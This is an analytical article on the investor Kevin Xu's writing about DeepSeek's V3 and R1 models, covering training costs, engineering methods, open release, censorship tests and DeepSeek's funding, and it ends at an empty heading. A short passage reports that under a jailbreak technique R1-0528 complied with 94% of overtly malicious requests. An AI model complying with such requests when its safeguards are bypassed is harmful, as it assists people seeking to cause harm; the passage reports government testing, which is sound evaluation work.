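# Kevin Xu's analysis of DeepSeek and its V3 and R1 models

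## Kevin Xu, DeepSeek and the cost of training V3

Kevin Xu is a technology investor who writes *Interconnected*, a weekly newsletter in English and Chinese about technology, business and government. From January 2025 he published a series of analyses of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) lab whose models V3 and R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, apparently at a small fraction of the cost. He wrote about why V3 was cheap to train, what followed from R1's free release, why shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell, and what this meant for the American lead in computing power. Much of his argument is based on the cost of the computing time used to train V3, which was about $6 million.

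Kevin Xu previously worked at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where developers share code, and at the White House and the US Department of Commerce under President Obama, according to his newsletter's page. He now runs an investment fund, Interconnected Capital, so he writes about AI with money at stake. His *2024 Annual Letter*, dated 2 February 2025, describes the fund as long-only, meaning that it buys shares in the hope that they rise and does not bet on falls. (His website now calls it a "global technology hedge fund".) Its seven holdings on 1 January 2025 included Nebius, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, and the Chinese provider Kingsoft Cloud, but not Nvidia itself. A holder of such shares gains if businesses run more AI and loses if cheap models reduce demand for rented chips. This could affect Xu's arguments about demand for computing, though it is hard to say which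 way it pushes his view of DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek and its two models

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University, founded the fund in 2015, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China*. High-Flyer trades by algorithm, and in 2021 it bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It spun DeepSeek off in May 2023, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Xu writes that Liang approached venture capitalists but none invested, so the trading business funds the lab and passes chips on to it.

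The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the standard hardware for training AI models. Most developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's own software layer. In October 2022 the US government introduced export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and blocked both the A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The H800 computes as fast as an H100 but transfers data between chips more slowly, which matters when thousands of chips work on one model. In 2023 the US banned sales of the H800 to China too, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes.

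DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, on 26 December 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024). The model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of one). Each step therefore takes far less computation than it would if the model used all of its parameters. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in FP8, an eight-bit number format that is less precise than 16- or 32-bit formats but takes less memory and computation.

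DeepSeek followed with R1 on 20 January (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. V3 and R1 both have open weights, so anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. Xu usually calls this "open source", though strictly that would also require the training data and code. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, which is one reason people confuse the costs of the two.

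### The bill for V3

The $6 million figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the number of GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
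| Context extension (training on longer texts) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (turning the result into an assistant) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek gives a pre-training rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2,664,000 GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. On the cluster's 2,048 H800s, that would take about 54 days, which is consistent with the company's statement that pre-training finished in under two months.

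The GPU-hours also don't require exceptional efficiency. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, this is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a sixth of an H800's theoretical peak in FP8. Epoch AI argues in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek's use of its chips was unspectacular, and that the real puzzle is why the run cost so much.

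The dollar estimate for training V3 is less certain than the count of GPU hours because it assumes a price of $2 per GPU hour. DeepSeek mostly runs its own servers, so it was not billed at that rate. Each extra dollar in the assumed hourly price adds about $2.8 million to the total.

The $5.576 million covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek stated in the same paragraph as the total that the costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a model to see how much it contributed.) The figure also excludes salaries. During post-training, DeepSeek gave V3 some of the reasoning ability of an early R1-series model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training can hardly include the computing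 time needed to build that earlier model.

### Estimates of the wider cost

In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, tried to estimate what the table leaves out. The article appeared in his newsletter, Interconnects, which has no connection with Xu's. He started with experiments, because labs usually test ideas in many small runs before they commit to a large one. He thought the pre-training experiments for V3 probably took two to four times the computing that DeepSeek reported, which would come to between $11 million and $22 million at $2 an hour. He had no records from DeepSeek, so he judged the multiplier from how other labs work, including his own. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for a model called Tülu 3.

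Lambert's better-known figure is the cost of running the whole lab for a year, which he put at "closer to $500M", or $1 billion or more if the lab were in the United States. He cited outside estimates that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s. He reckoned that the chips alone for a large cluster of H100s would probably cost over $1 billion at a market price of $30,000 each, and concluded that DeepSeek's computing must cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Electricity added more than $10 million, as did the salaries of the V3 paper's 139 technical authors.

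Nearly all of the $500 million is therefore for chips, the least certain part of the estimate. At $30,000 each, $1 billion buys about 33,000 H100s. An H100 is much more powerful than an A100, so this looks high compared with the estimates that Lambert cited. He said that he did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its GPUs, and that he knew little about the cost of doing business in China. Still, the true cost does seem to be well above that of the training run alone. If an H800 sold for as much as an H100, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $61 million to buy, eleven times the cost of running them.

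Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, based their estimates on DeepSeek's hardware. On 31 January 2025, they wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. They counted about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, and mentioned orders for many more H20s, another cut-down chip that US rules still allowed at the time. They put total server spending at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million.

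The $1.6 billion figure works out to $32,000 for each of 50,000 GPUs, so it depends on that count being right. The firm presents the count as a belief and refers readers to its Accelerator Model, a separate product, for the detail. DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, which uses some of them for trading. It is probably safer to rely on a more cautious claim in the same post, that the firm was "confident" DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

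Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline "wrong" and compared it to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. That is a fair criticism of the headline, but not of DeepSeek's table, which gives the cost of one run. Lambert's figure covers a year of running a lab that was also building R1, and SemiAnalysis's covers a stock of machines that will be used for several years. After a reader pointed to DeepSeek's sentence about exclusions, Lambert added a note to his post saying that his complaint was mostly with the public reaction. GPU-hours are the better measure for comparing V3's efficiency with another model's. The cost of building a lab that can produce a V3 is on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars.

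### Xu's changing description

In January 2025 Xu wrote in Interconnected that training V3 had cost "roughly $6 million worth of GPU hours", and that Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 would have cost 11 times more. The phrase is accurate because it refers only to the cost of computing time. But Xu didn't mention in that sentence that the figure assumed a price of $2 per GPU hour and excluded research, and a hurried reader would have thought that $6 million was the full cost of developing the model.

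He was more dismissive in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an early 2025 interview with the podcaster Jordan Schneider. Xu was explaining why R1 had drawn little attention in its first week. After Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure, was announced, he said, people noticed something that "costs so much less to train". He added that "the numbers are obviously cherry-picked", but did not say which numbers. He was talking about the R1 paper, but as Patel and colleagues remarked, it contained no training costs at the time, so he presumably meant the figures for V3.

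By August Xu had completely conflated V3 and R1. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, an open-weights model, and stated that the larger version took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours to train. In Interconnected, Xu called this "most certainly misleading" because it ignored all the resources spent before the final run. He thought DeepSeek's claim "of only using 2.66 million H800 GPU hours to train R1" was misleading in the same way, and that it had caused a 17% fall in Nvidia's shares.

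DeepSeek made no such claim. The 2.66 million hours cover V3's pre-training, and as of August 2025 the company had not published any figure for R1. Xu is right that the price of a final run is a poor guide to what a lab has spent, but "misleading" seems too harsh, because DeepSeek's December 2024 report listed what the total excluded right next to it.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost on 17 September 2025, in the supplementary material to a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. This was the first estimate the company had released, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The current text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the same cost table.

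DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for correct answers. This took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Creating examples for the next stage of training took another 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek then trained R1 itself on the same number of chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the usual $2 per GPU-hour, so Xu's figure for R1 was 18 times too high.

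Investing.com also made a mistake. In *DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000* (2025), it reported the $294,000 cost alongside a training time of 80 hours on 512 chips, but those 80 hours account for only $82,000 of that cost.

The $294,000 is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, as Elizabeth Gibney pointed out in Scientific American. The unrounded figures add up to about $5.9 million, or 2.93 million GPU-hours, from raw text to finished reasoning model. Xu's 2.66 million was therefore close to the cumulative total, but he attributed it to the wrong model. The R1 figure has the same limits as the V3 figure. The table counts only H800 hours, so it leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trials of its method on a smaller model, which used A100s.

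The disclosure weakens one of SemiAnalysis's arguments. In January, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had deliberately not said how much computing R1 took. Reinforcement learning and generating training data both need a lot of computing, and they thought a published number would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it let on. DeepSeek says that creating the data cost $10,000 and that the reinforcement learning ran on a quarter as many chips as V3's pre-training. A lab would not need 50,000 GPUs for that, though it might well need them for the experiments that came before.

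## Xu's explanation of V3's efficiency, January 2025

Eight days after V3 came out, Xu published an essay that attributed its low cost more to how DeepSeek was organised than to the model itself. Interconnected's *Archive* dates the essay, "DeepSeek's Three Idiosyncratic Advantages", to 3 January 2025, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Edge* reprinted a long excerpt. Xu argued that DeepSeek had three advantages that few, if any, other leading labs shared. He wanted readers to understand them so that they would neither exaggerate nor underrate V3's significance. He repeated the warning after R1 came out, telling ChinaTalk that most people "should pause before extrapolating a larger pattern" from DeepSeek.

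### The three advantages

The first advantage was that DeepSeek had no business model. Liang wanted to do pure research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and High-Flyer funded the lab, so it did not need to earn money from its models. Xu thought this mattered because researchers at commercial labs, who want GPUs for experiments, compete with the sales side, which wants them to serve paying customers. At DeepSeek, he wrote, a researcher with an idea could simply do a training run.

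DeepSeek also ran its own data centre. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud at the time, Anthropic on Amazon's, and the Chinese startup 01.ai on Alibaba's. Xu accepted that renting lets researchers focus on research while the cloud company looks after the machines. But each cloud works a little differently, and a team that is short of chips gains a lot from knowing exactly how its own are connected.

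The third advantage Xu described, skill at fitting software to hardware, follows from the other two. Engineers develop this skill when they are free to experiment on machines they know well. His evidence came from the infrastructure section of DeepSeek's V3 report, which he called "by far the most interesting section".

The claim about the data centre is well supported. NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia, describes (2025) how DeepSeek built its own clusters, including Fire-Flyer 2, which linked the 10,000 A100s. The claim about internal politics is harder to check. Xu told ChinaTalk it was "based on my observation", and he gave no figures on how DeepSeek allocates its GPUs. High-Flyer's traders presumably want some of the same chips.

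A lab also may not need the first two advantages to acquire the third, since a shortage of chips gives any lab a reason to write better software. Tencent is one of China's largest technology companies and has a business model, but it had used software techniques to train advanced models on chips that US rules allowed, as Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in the same ChinaTalk article.

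### How DeepSeek saved chip time

Xu singled out a scheduling method called DualPipe, the FP8 number format, and the code that moves data between chips. All three help with a problem caused by V3's mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek spread the experts (small subnetworks that each handle only some of the tokens) over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the chips had to keep passing tokens to one another and collecting the results. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication took about as long as the computation. If the chips had done one and then the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

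DualPipe overlaps computation and communication between chips. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages and put each stage on different chips. In training, a batch of text passes forward through the stages to produce predictions, and then corrections pass backward to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs a forward step for one batch with a backward step for another, so a chip can compute one while it exchanges data for the other. It also feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline, which reduces the time chips spend waiting for work. DualPipe requires the system to hold two copies of the parameters in memory.

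DeepSeek's report gives formulas for the waiting time that remains. If a forward step takes one unit of time and a backward step takes two, divided equally between its two parts, and communication is ignored, then with 16 stages a common older schedule wastes 45 units, a 2023 method called ZeroBubble wastes 15, and DualPipe wastes 14. On these assumptions DualPipe is barely better than ZeroBubble, from which it borrows the idea of splitting the backward step, so its main contribution was hiding the communication.

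The communication code was Xu's favourite part. He worked out that 2,048 H800s probably meant 256 servers of eight chips each. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry 160 gigabytes a second, while the InfiniBand network between servers carries only 50. DeepSeek therefore tried to send as little as possible over the slower network:

1. The software sends each token to experts on at most four servers.
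2. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each of those servers, however many experts it needs there.
3. NVLink then passes it on to the right chips inside the server.

NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so a token can reach an average of 3.2 experts per server before NVLink becomes the bottleneck. Across four servers, a token could reach about 13 of these experts with the same communication overhead, but V3 uses only eight per token. The code occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip.

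FP8 numbers take up half the memory of the 16-bit numbers that labs commonly use, and in theory the chip can multiply them twice as fast. DeepSeek also sent data to the experts in FP8, which cut network traffic. Xu mostly discussed the memory saving and described the method as a bet that lower precision would not make the model worse.

DeepSeek took several steps to reduce that risk. FP8 covers a narrow range of values, so software has to scale numbers to fit, and one very large number can push the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time, which limits the damage to one group. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 terms. It kept the most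 sensitive parts of the model in higher precision throughout.

DeepSeek tested FP8 training on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with a 16-bit format. This is good evidence that FP8 did little harm to V3, although DeepSeek did not train a 16-bit version of V3 for comparison.

### Where the elevenfold saving came from

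These methods are impressive, but they don't explain most of the elevenfold gap in cost between V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that Xu described in Interconnected. In the excerpt explaining V3's efficiency, he never mentions mixture-of-experts, which is a large omission.

Neither company published the comparison below, but it needs only the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also uses. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all of its parameters for every token. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual figure for the model's training time is about 30.8 million GPU-hours, which is probably where Xu's ratio comes from.

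| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million (H800) | about 30.8 million (H100) | 11.0 |

V3 needed about 11 times fewer GPU-hours because it needed about 11 times fewer operations, and nearly all of that difference comes from V3 using fewer parameters for each token. DeepSeek's chips did about 4% less arithmetic per hour than Meta's, but this gap disappears if one counts only V3's pre-training.

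The engineering made DeepSeek's chips about as productive as Meta's. This was still an achievement, because DeepSeek's chips had slower links and its model needed far more communication than a dense one. But DeepSeek also used FP8, which is in theory up to twice as fast as the 16-bit format Meta used to train Llama, and it seems to have lost most of that advantage elsewhere.

Xu's explanation is incomplete, though not wrong. Mixture-of-experts reduced the work, and the methods he admired kept waiting time from cancelling out the saving. The design also needed a new way to spread work among the experts. A model may learn to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Labs usually discourage this by adding a penalty during training, but a large penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's selection score,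 lowering the bias when the expert had too much work and raising it when the expert had too little. The bias affects only which experts the model chooses, not how much weight it gives to their outputs.

The calculation explains why V3 was cheaper to train than Llama, but not why a model with 37 billion active parameters performed as well as one with 405 billion. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, which must help, and DeepSeek also credits changes such as training the model to predict more than one token ahead. The quality of the training data may matter just as much.

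### Whether other labs could copy it

Xu concluded that DeepSeek's achievement "may be hard to replicate elsewhere". He compared the company to a university lab with plenty of computing power and no need to apply for grants.

Mixture-of-experts, the part of V3 that saved the most, was also the easiest to copy. Gupta noted in ChinaTalk that ChatGPT, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen already used it. In the same article, Lambert expected Meta to adopt it within months, and Meta did so with Llama 4 in April 2025. DeepSeek had also published a detailed description of its engineering.

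OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful test of Xu's explanation, because OpenAI had customers, investors and rented data centres. Its larger version took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, fewer than V3. That version is smaller than V3 and came out more than seven months later, so the comparison is loose. Still, a lab with none of the three advantages Xu saw in DeepSeek could evidently train a capable model with a similar amount of chip time.

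By the middle of 2025 Xu himself was writing about a pattern. Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, published in June, noted that the top three open models in one ranking came from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax, a startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent. "One's a dot", he wrote, two make a line and three make a trend. He drew on an interview with Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to name three advantages that belonged to China and not to any one company:

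- **Expertise.** China produces 47% of the top undergraduate talent in AI, according to a research project called MacroPolo, and its factories and biotech firms employ many specialists who can help to train models for particular industries.
- **Data.** Chinese industry generates a lot of high-quality data. Chinese labs can also use both the Chinese and the global internet, while most American labs have stayed out of the Chinese market.
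- **Openness by default.** Chinese labs have close ties to universities, where researchers normally share their work. Labs that were behind also had a commercial reason to give models away, since this erodes the leader's advantage.

The argument about data is probably the weakest. Xu admits that censors constantly delete Chinese web pages, which makes them an unreliable source, and he doesn't measure how much the industrial data helps. The argument about openness is better, but it explains why Chinese labs release their models, not why V3 was cheap.

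None of these is among the three advantages he had listed in January. The essay also treats commercial rivalry as more useful. After R1 appeared, Alibaba's AI team cancelled its new year holiday, slept at the office and released Qwen 2.5 Max eight days later. Xu called competition between labs "a key catalyst of advancement". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek did well because it was free of commercial pressure, though perhaps good research can come from either competition or freedom from that pressure.

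Xu tried to reconcile the two accounts in March 2026. Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source* says that DeepSeek "may be an anomaly" because of its hedge fund origin, but that the other Chinese labs are the fairly predictable result of two decades of open-source work. He starts with Alibaba, which spent the five years to 2013 replacing IBM and Oracle products with open-source software and ordinary servers. Volunteers then taught Chinese developers how to run open projects, and startups began to create their own. Huawei became seriously involved after the US blacklisted it in 2019. The government made open source part of its technology planning only in 2021, so Xu thinks officials followed the developers.

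Xu discloses that he led international expansion at GitHub, worked for one of the startups he praises, and advised another. He knows the subject well, but he may give open source more credit than an outsider would.

In January 2025 Xu named Moonshot, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi models, among the labs whose investors expected revenue. By March 2026 he was praising how it launched its models and how quickly it had turned a popular open-source agent into a paid service. He had also conceded, in Interconnected's *No Business Model* (January 2026), that DeepSeek's models were no longer the most capable open models, the cheapest or the most open. Labs with investors and customers had overtaken DeepSeek in about a year. That counts against the view that its results were hard to replicate, although the price a lab charges is weak evidence of what it spent on training.

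### DeepSeek takes outside money

Xu responded to DeepSeek's lost lead by putting more weight on its structure. In the same January 2026 essay, he called the lack of a business model DeepSeek's "only enduring advantage". Liang had still taken no outside money, and High-Flyer had made more than $700 million in profit the year before. Xu argued that it is "not obvious" that good research always needs more computing power, and quoted the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who pointed out that the experiments behind several famous advances used few chips. Xu also thought that a lab without a valuation or valuable stock options would suffer less from envy and poaching. He wrote that if DeepSeek ever let investors in, what made it special "would be ruined for good".

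Five months later, DeepSeek let in outside investors and raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation of over $50 billion, according to Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. The deal closed on 16 June 2026. A second round of about 100 billion yuan followed in October, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At the June exchange rate, the two rounds total about $22 billion, or some 30 times High-Flyer's 2025 profit. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors.

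Xu told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that DeepSeek would probably keep its structure "for at least another year or two". It did so for about sixteen months, so he was narrowly right. He was less accurate about why it would change. He thought looser export controls might force DeepSeek to raise money quickly so that it could buy Nvidia chips.

Huxiu gives two other reasons, in an article reposted from a WeChat account. The first is that DeepSeek was losing staff. The technical report for its V4 model, released in April 2026, marked 10 of nearly 300 authors as having left, and larger companies had hired some of the lab's best-known researchers. Employees held stock options, but nobody could tell what they were worth because no investor had ever valued the company. If this is right, the lack of a valuation made poaching easier, which is the opposite of what Xu had argued. The article partly retells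 other outlets' reports, so some details may be unreliable.

The second reason is the cost of computing. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia that would draw about a gigawatt, more than High-Flyer could easily pay for alone. Liang seems to have decided that his researchers did need much more computing power. DeepSeek would still run its own machines, which is the second advantage Xu named.

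It is too early to say whether the investors have harmed DeepSeek. Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first round and still owns more than 75% of the company, while most of the outside institutions hold their shares indirectly and cannot sell them for five years. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI. Investor pressure may come later, because DeepSeek is preparing to list on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2027. According to Huxiu, the company took in 475 million yuan and lost 715 million in the first seven months of 2026.

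## R1's open release and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, less than a month after V3. Xu thought R1 mattered mainly because DeepSeek had given it away, not because the company was Chinese. A week after the release, investors sold Nvidia's shares in a panic. Xu eventually decided that they had been right about DeepSeek's ability but wrong about what it meant for the chip industry.

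### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek published R1's weights along with a paper on how it had trained the model. It used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek invited developers to "distill & commercialize freely", and customers of its paid service could now train other models on R1's outputs. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1. DeepSeek said that R1 performed as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and that the two largest of the smaller models matched o1-mini.

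People who did not want to run R1 themselves could pay DeepSeek $2.19 per million tokens of output. They could also read the model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI hid in o1. Xu called R1 the first model to show its reasoning, and thought this openness won users' trust. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, DeepSeek's preview version had already displayed its reasoning, but allowed only 50 messages a day.

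### Open against closed

On 7 February Xu published *DeepSeek Diffusion* with the subtitle "It's about open vs closed, not (just) about the US vs China". He explained the commercial side of the contest between open and closed models to ChinaTalk. A company that wants to summarise customer service scripts or search its internal documents doesn't need the best model, and Xu thought OpenAI's prices were probably too high for such work. The company could run R1 on any cloud it liked. Even Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had put R1 on its Azure cloud. A free model of this quality makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge a premium, whichever country it comes from.

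The Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, unsurprisingly took the same view in *DeepSeek Proves It*, describing a struggle between "the forces of open and the forces of closed". *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* agreed that open models were turning the underlying technology into a commodity, but gave more weight to where models came from. It argued that if the United States discouraged open models, many businesses would end up using ones that reflected Chinese values.

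Some evidence suggests that businesses and developers wanted what Xu described. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

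In the same evaluation, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks, which counts against the idea that DeepSeek was the cheap option. A model with a low price per token can still cost more to use if it needs more tokens to finish the job. NIST was not a disinterested judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

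### R1 and gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Xu argued in Interconnected that it would have looked different without R1. He pointed first to its Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as R1's, whereas Meta required a separate commercial licence for products with more than 700 million monthly users. gpt-oss also showed its full chain of thought, which OpenAI had previously hidden partly because rivals could use it for distillation. OpenAI also published the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, as DeepSeek had done. DeepSeek had also released a set of its engineering tools in February.

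Xu infers the influence from real similarities, two of which would probably have appeared without it. A model with open weights runs on the user's own machine, so its maker has no practical way to hide the chain of thought, and users need the tokenizer to run the model. The licence was a choice, though Alibaba also used Apache 2.0 for Qwen. Xu suggested another reason for showing the reasoning. Labs were now selling agents, and people want to see what steps an agent takes on their behalf.

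The timing is better evidence of R1's influence. Within weeks of R1's release, and about six months before OpenAI released its open model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been on "the wrong side of history" about open source. This suggests that R1 helped persuade OpenAI to release an open model at all, which seems more likely than that R1 determined the details.

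gpt-oss also provides a rough check on whether users cared more about openness than nationality. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, CAISI compared downloads in the first month after release. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss must have had more than twice as many as R1. Developers were evidently happy to take an open model from an American company, even one that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rated below R1. gpt-oss is also much smaller and easier to run, which may account for most of the difference.

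By June 2026 Xu was worried that the US government might restrict open models. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, he and Nathan Lambert called them "the only counterweight" to a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. They wrote that American startups that could not afford those companies' prices were using open models every day, including Chinese ones. They argued that the government should support more open models at home, because restrictions would push other countries towards China's.

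Their argument about safety is weaker. They thought openness made models safer because more engineers could fix bugs and "tune out unwanted model behaviors, like censorship". That works for ordinary software, whose code people can read, but nobody can read 671 billion parameters that way. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, R1-0528, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This may be due to DeepSeek's training rather than its openness, but openness did not prevent it.

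### Where the censorship happens

Xu had looked into censorship in January 2025, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast that DeepSeek's model would not criticise Xi Jinping and would deny that Tiananmen Square happened. Xu suspected that the answers depended on where the model ran. He asked DeepSeek and Qwen whether any politically significant event had happened in China in 1989, and whether Xi was a good president.

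| Where the model ran | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's laptop | Answered both | Answered both |
| The maker's own site | Declined both | Answered on 1989, gave an error on Xi |
| Nebius, a European cloud | Refused on 1989, gave an official-sounding answer on Xi in Chinese | Answered both |

He concluded that the censorship happened in the cloud layer, the filters and rules that a hosting company puts around a model. A Western company could therefore avoid it by running the downloaded model on its own machines or on a cloud such as Nebius, in which his fund held shares. He thought Chinese cloud companies would struggle abroad because customers could not trust them to deliver even their own models uncensored.

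The Qwen results fit this conclusion, but DeepSeek's model still refused to discuss 1989 when hosted by Nebius, which ran its data centres in Finland and France. The laptop also ran an older model, DeepSeek-V2, apparently in a small version, so Xu was probably comparing different models as well as different hosts. He called the test "by no means a systematic assessment" and said it had taken him less than an hour. He later conceded to ChinaTalk that some of the censorship "occurs in the model as well".

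Much of R1's censorship remains in the version that anyone can download. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested that version with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them. It seldom refused outright. In a larger collection of censored prompts, 97% of the responses gave a stock answer favourable to China without the visible chain of thought that Xu admired, though these are the questions where readers might most want to check the reasoning.

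The larger collection contained 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. V3 censored about 13% of them, and the small distilled models censored at most 0.3%. These percentages show that DeepSeek's models differ a lot and that V2 was a poor predictor of R1's behavior, but they don't measure how often each model censors political questions in general, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had already censored. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a small test on Taiwan's sovereignty, R1 scored 0 out of 10 in Chinese, while an earlier DeepSeek chat model scored 5.

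Xu was still right that the host matters. Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when they ran it themselves, but was much stricter on its official website. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested models on company reports. Moonshot's own service refused 20 of his questions to Kimi K2.6, including six about Nintendo. The model answered all 20 when he sent identical requests through another company's service.

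DeepSeek's service also blocked questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company, apparently because the company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The service returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) had recorded a year earlier. But refusals remained in only 0.08% of Spörer's 23,736 attempts with Chinese models, and Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive texts. These findings support Xu's view that most businesses would rarely run into the problem.

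Open weights also let outsiders retrain a model. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 and released the result as *R1 1776*. Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and reported that its mathematics and reasoning had not suffered. On the prompts from *R1dacted*, the retrained model showed none of R1's usual forms of censorship.

A slant is probably harder to remove than a refusal. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove their official framing. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Later DeepSeek models still have the problem. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims, but only 18% of those involving claims critical of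 China. Xu's advice to download the model and fine-tune it is sound for most business uses, but a company that needs reliable answers about China would have to do much more testing.

### The crash of 27 January

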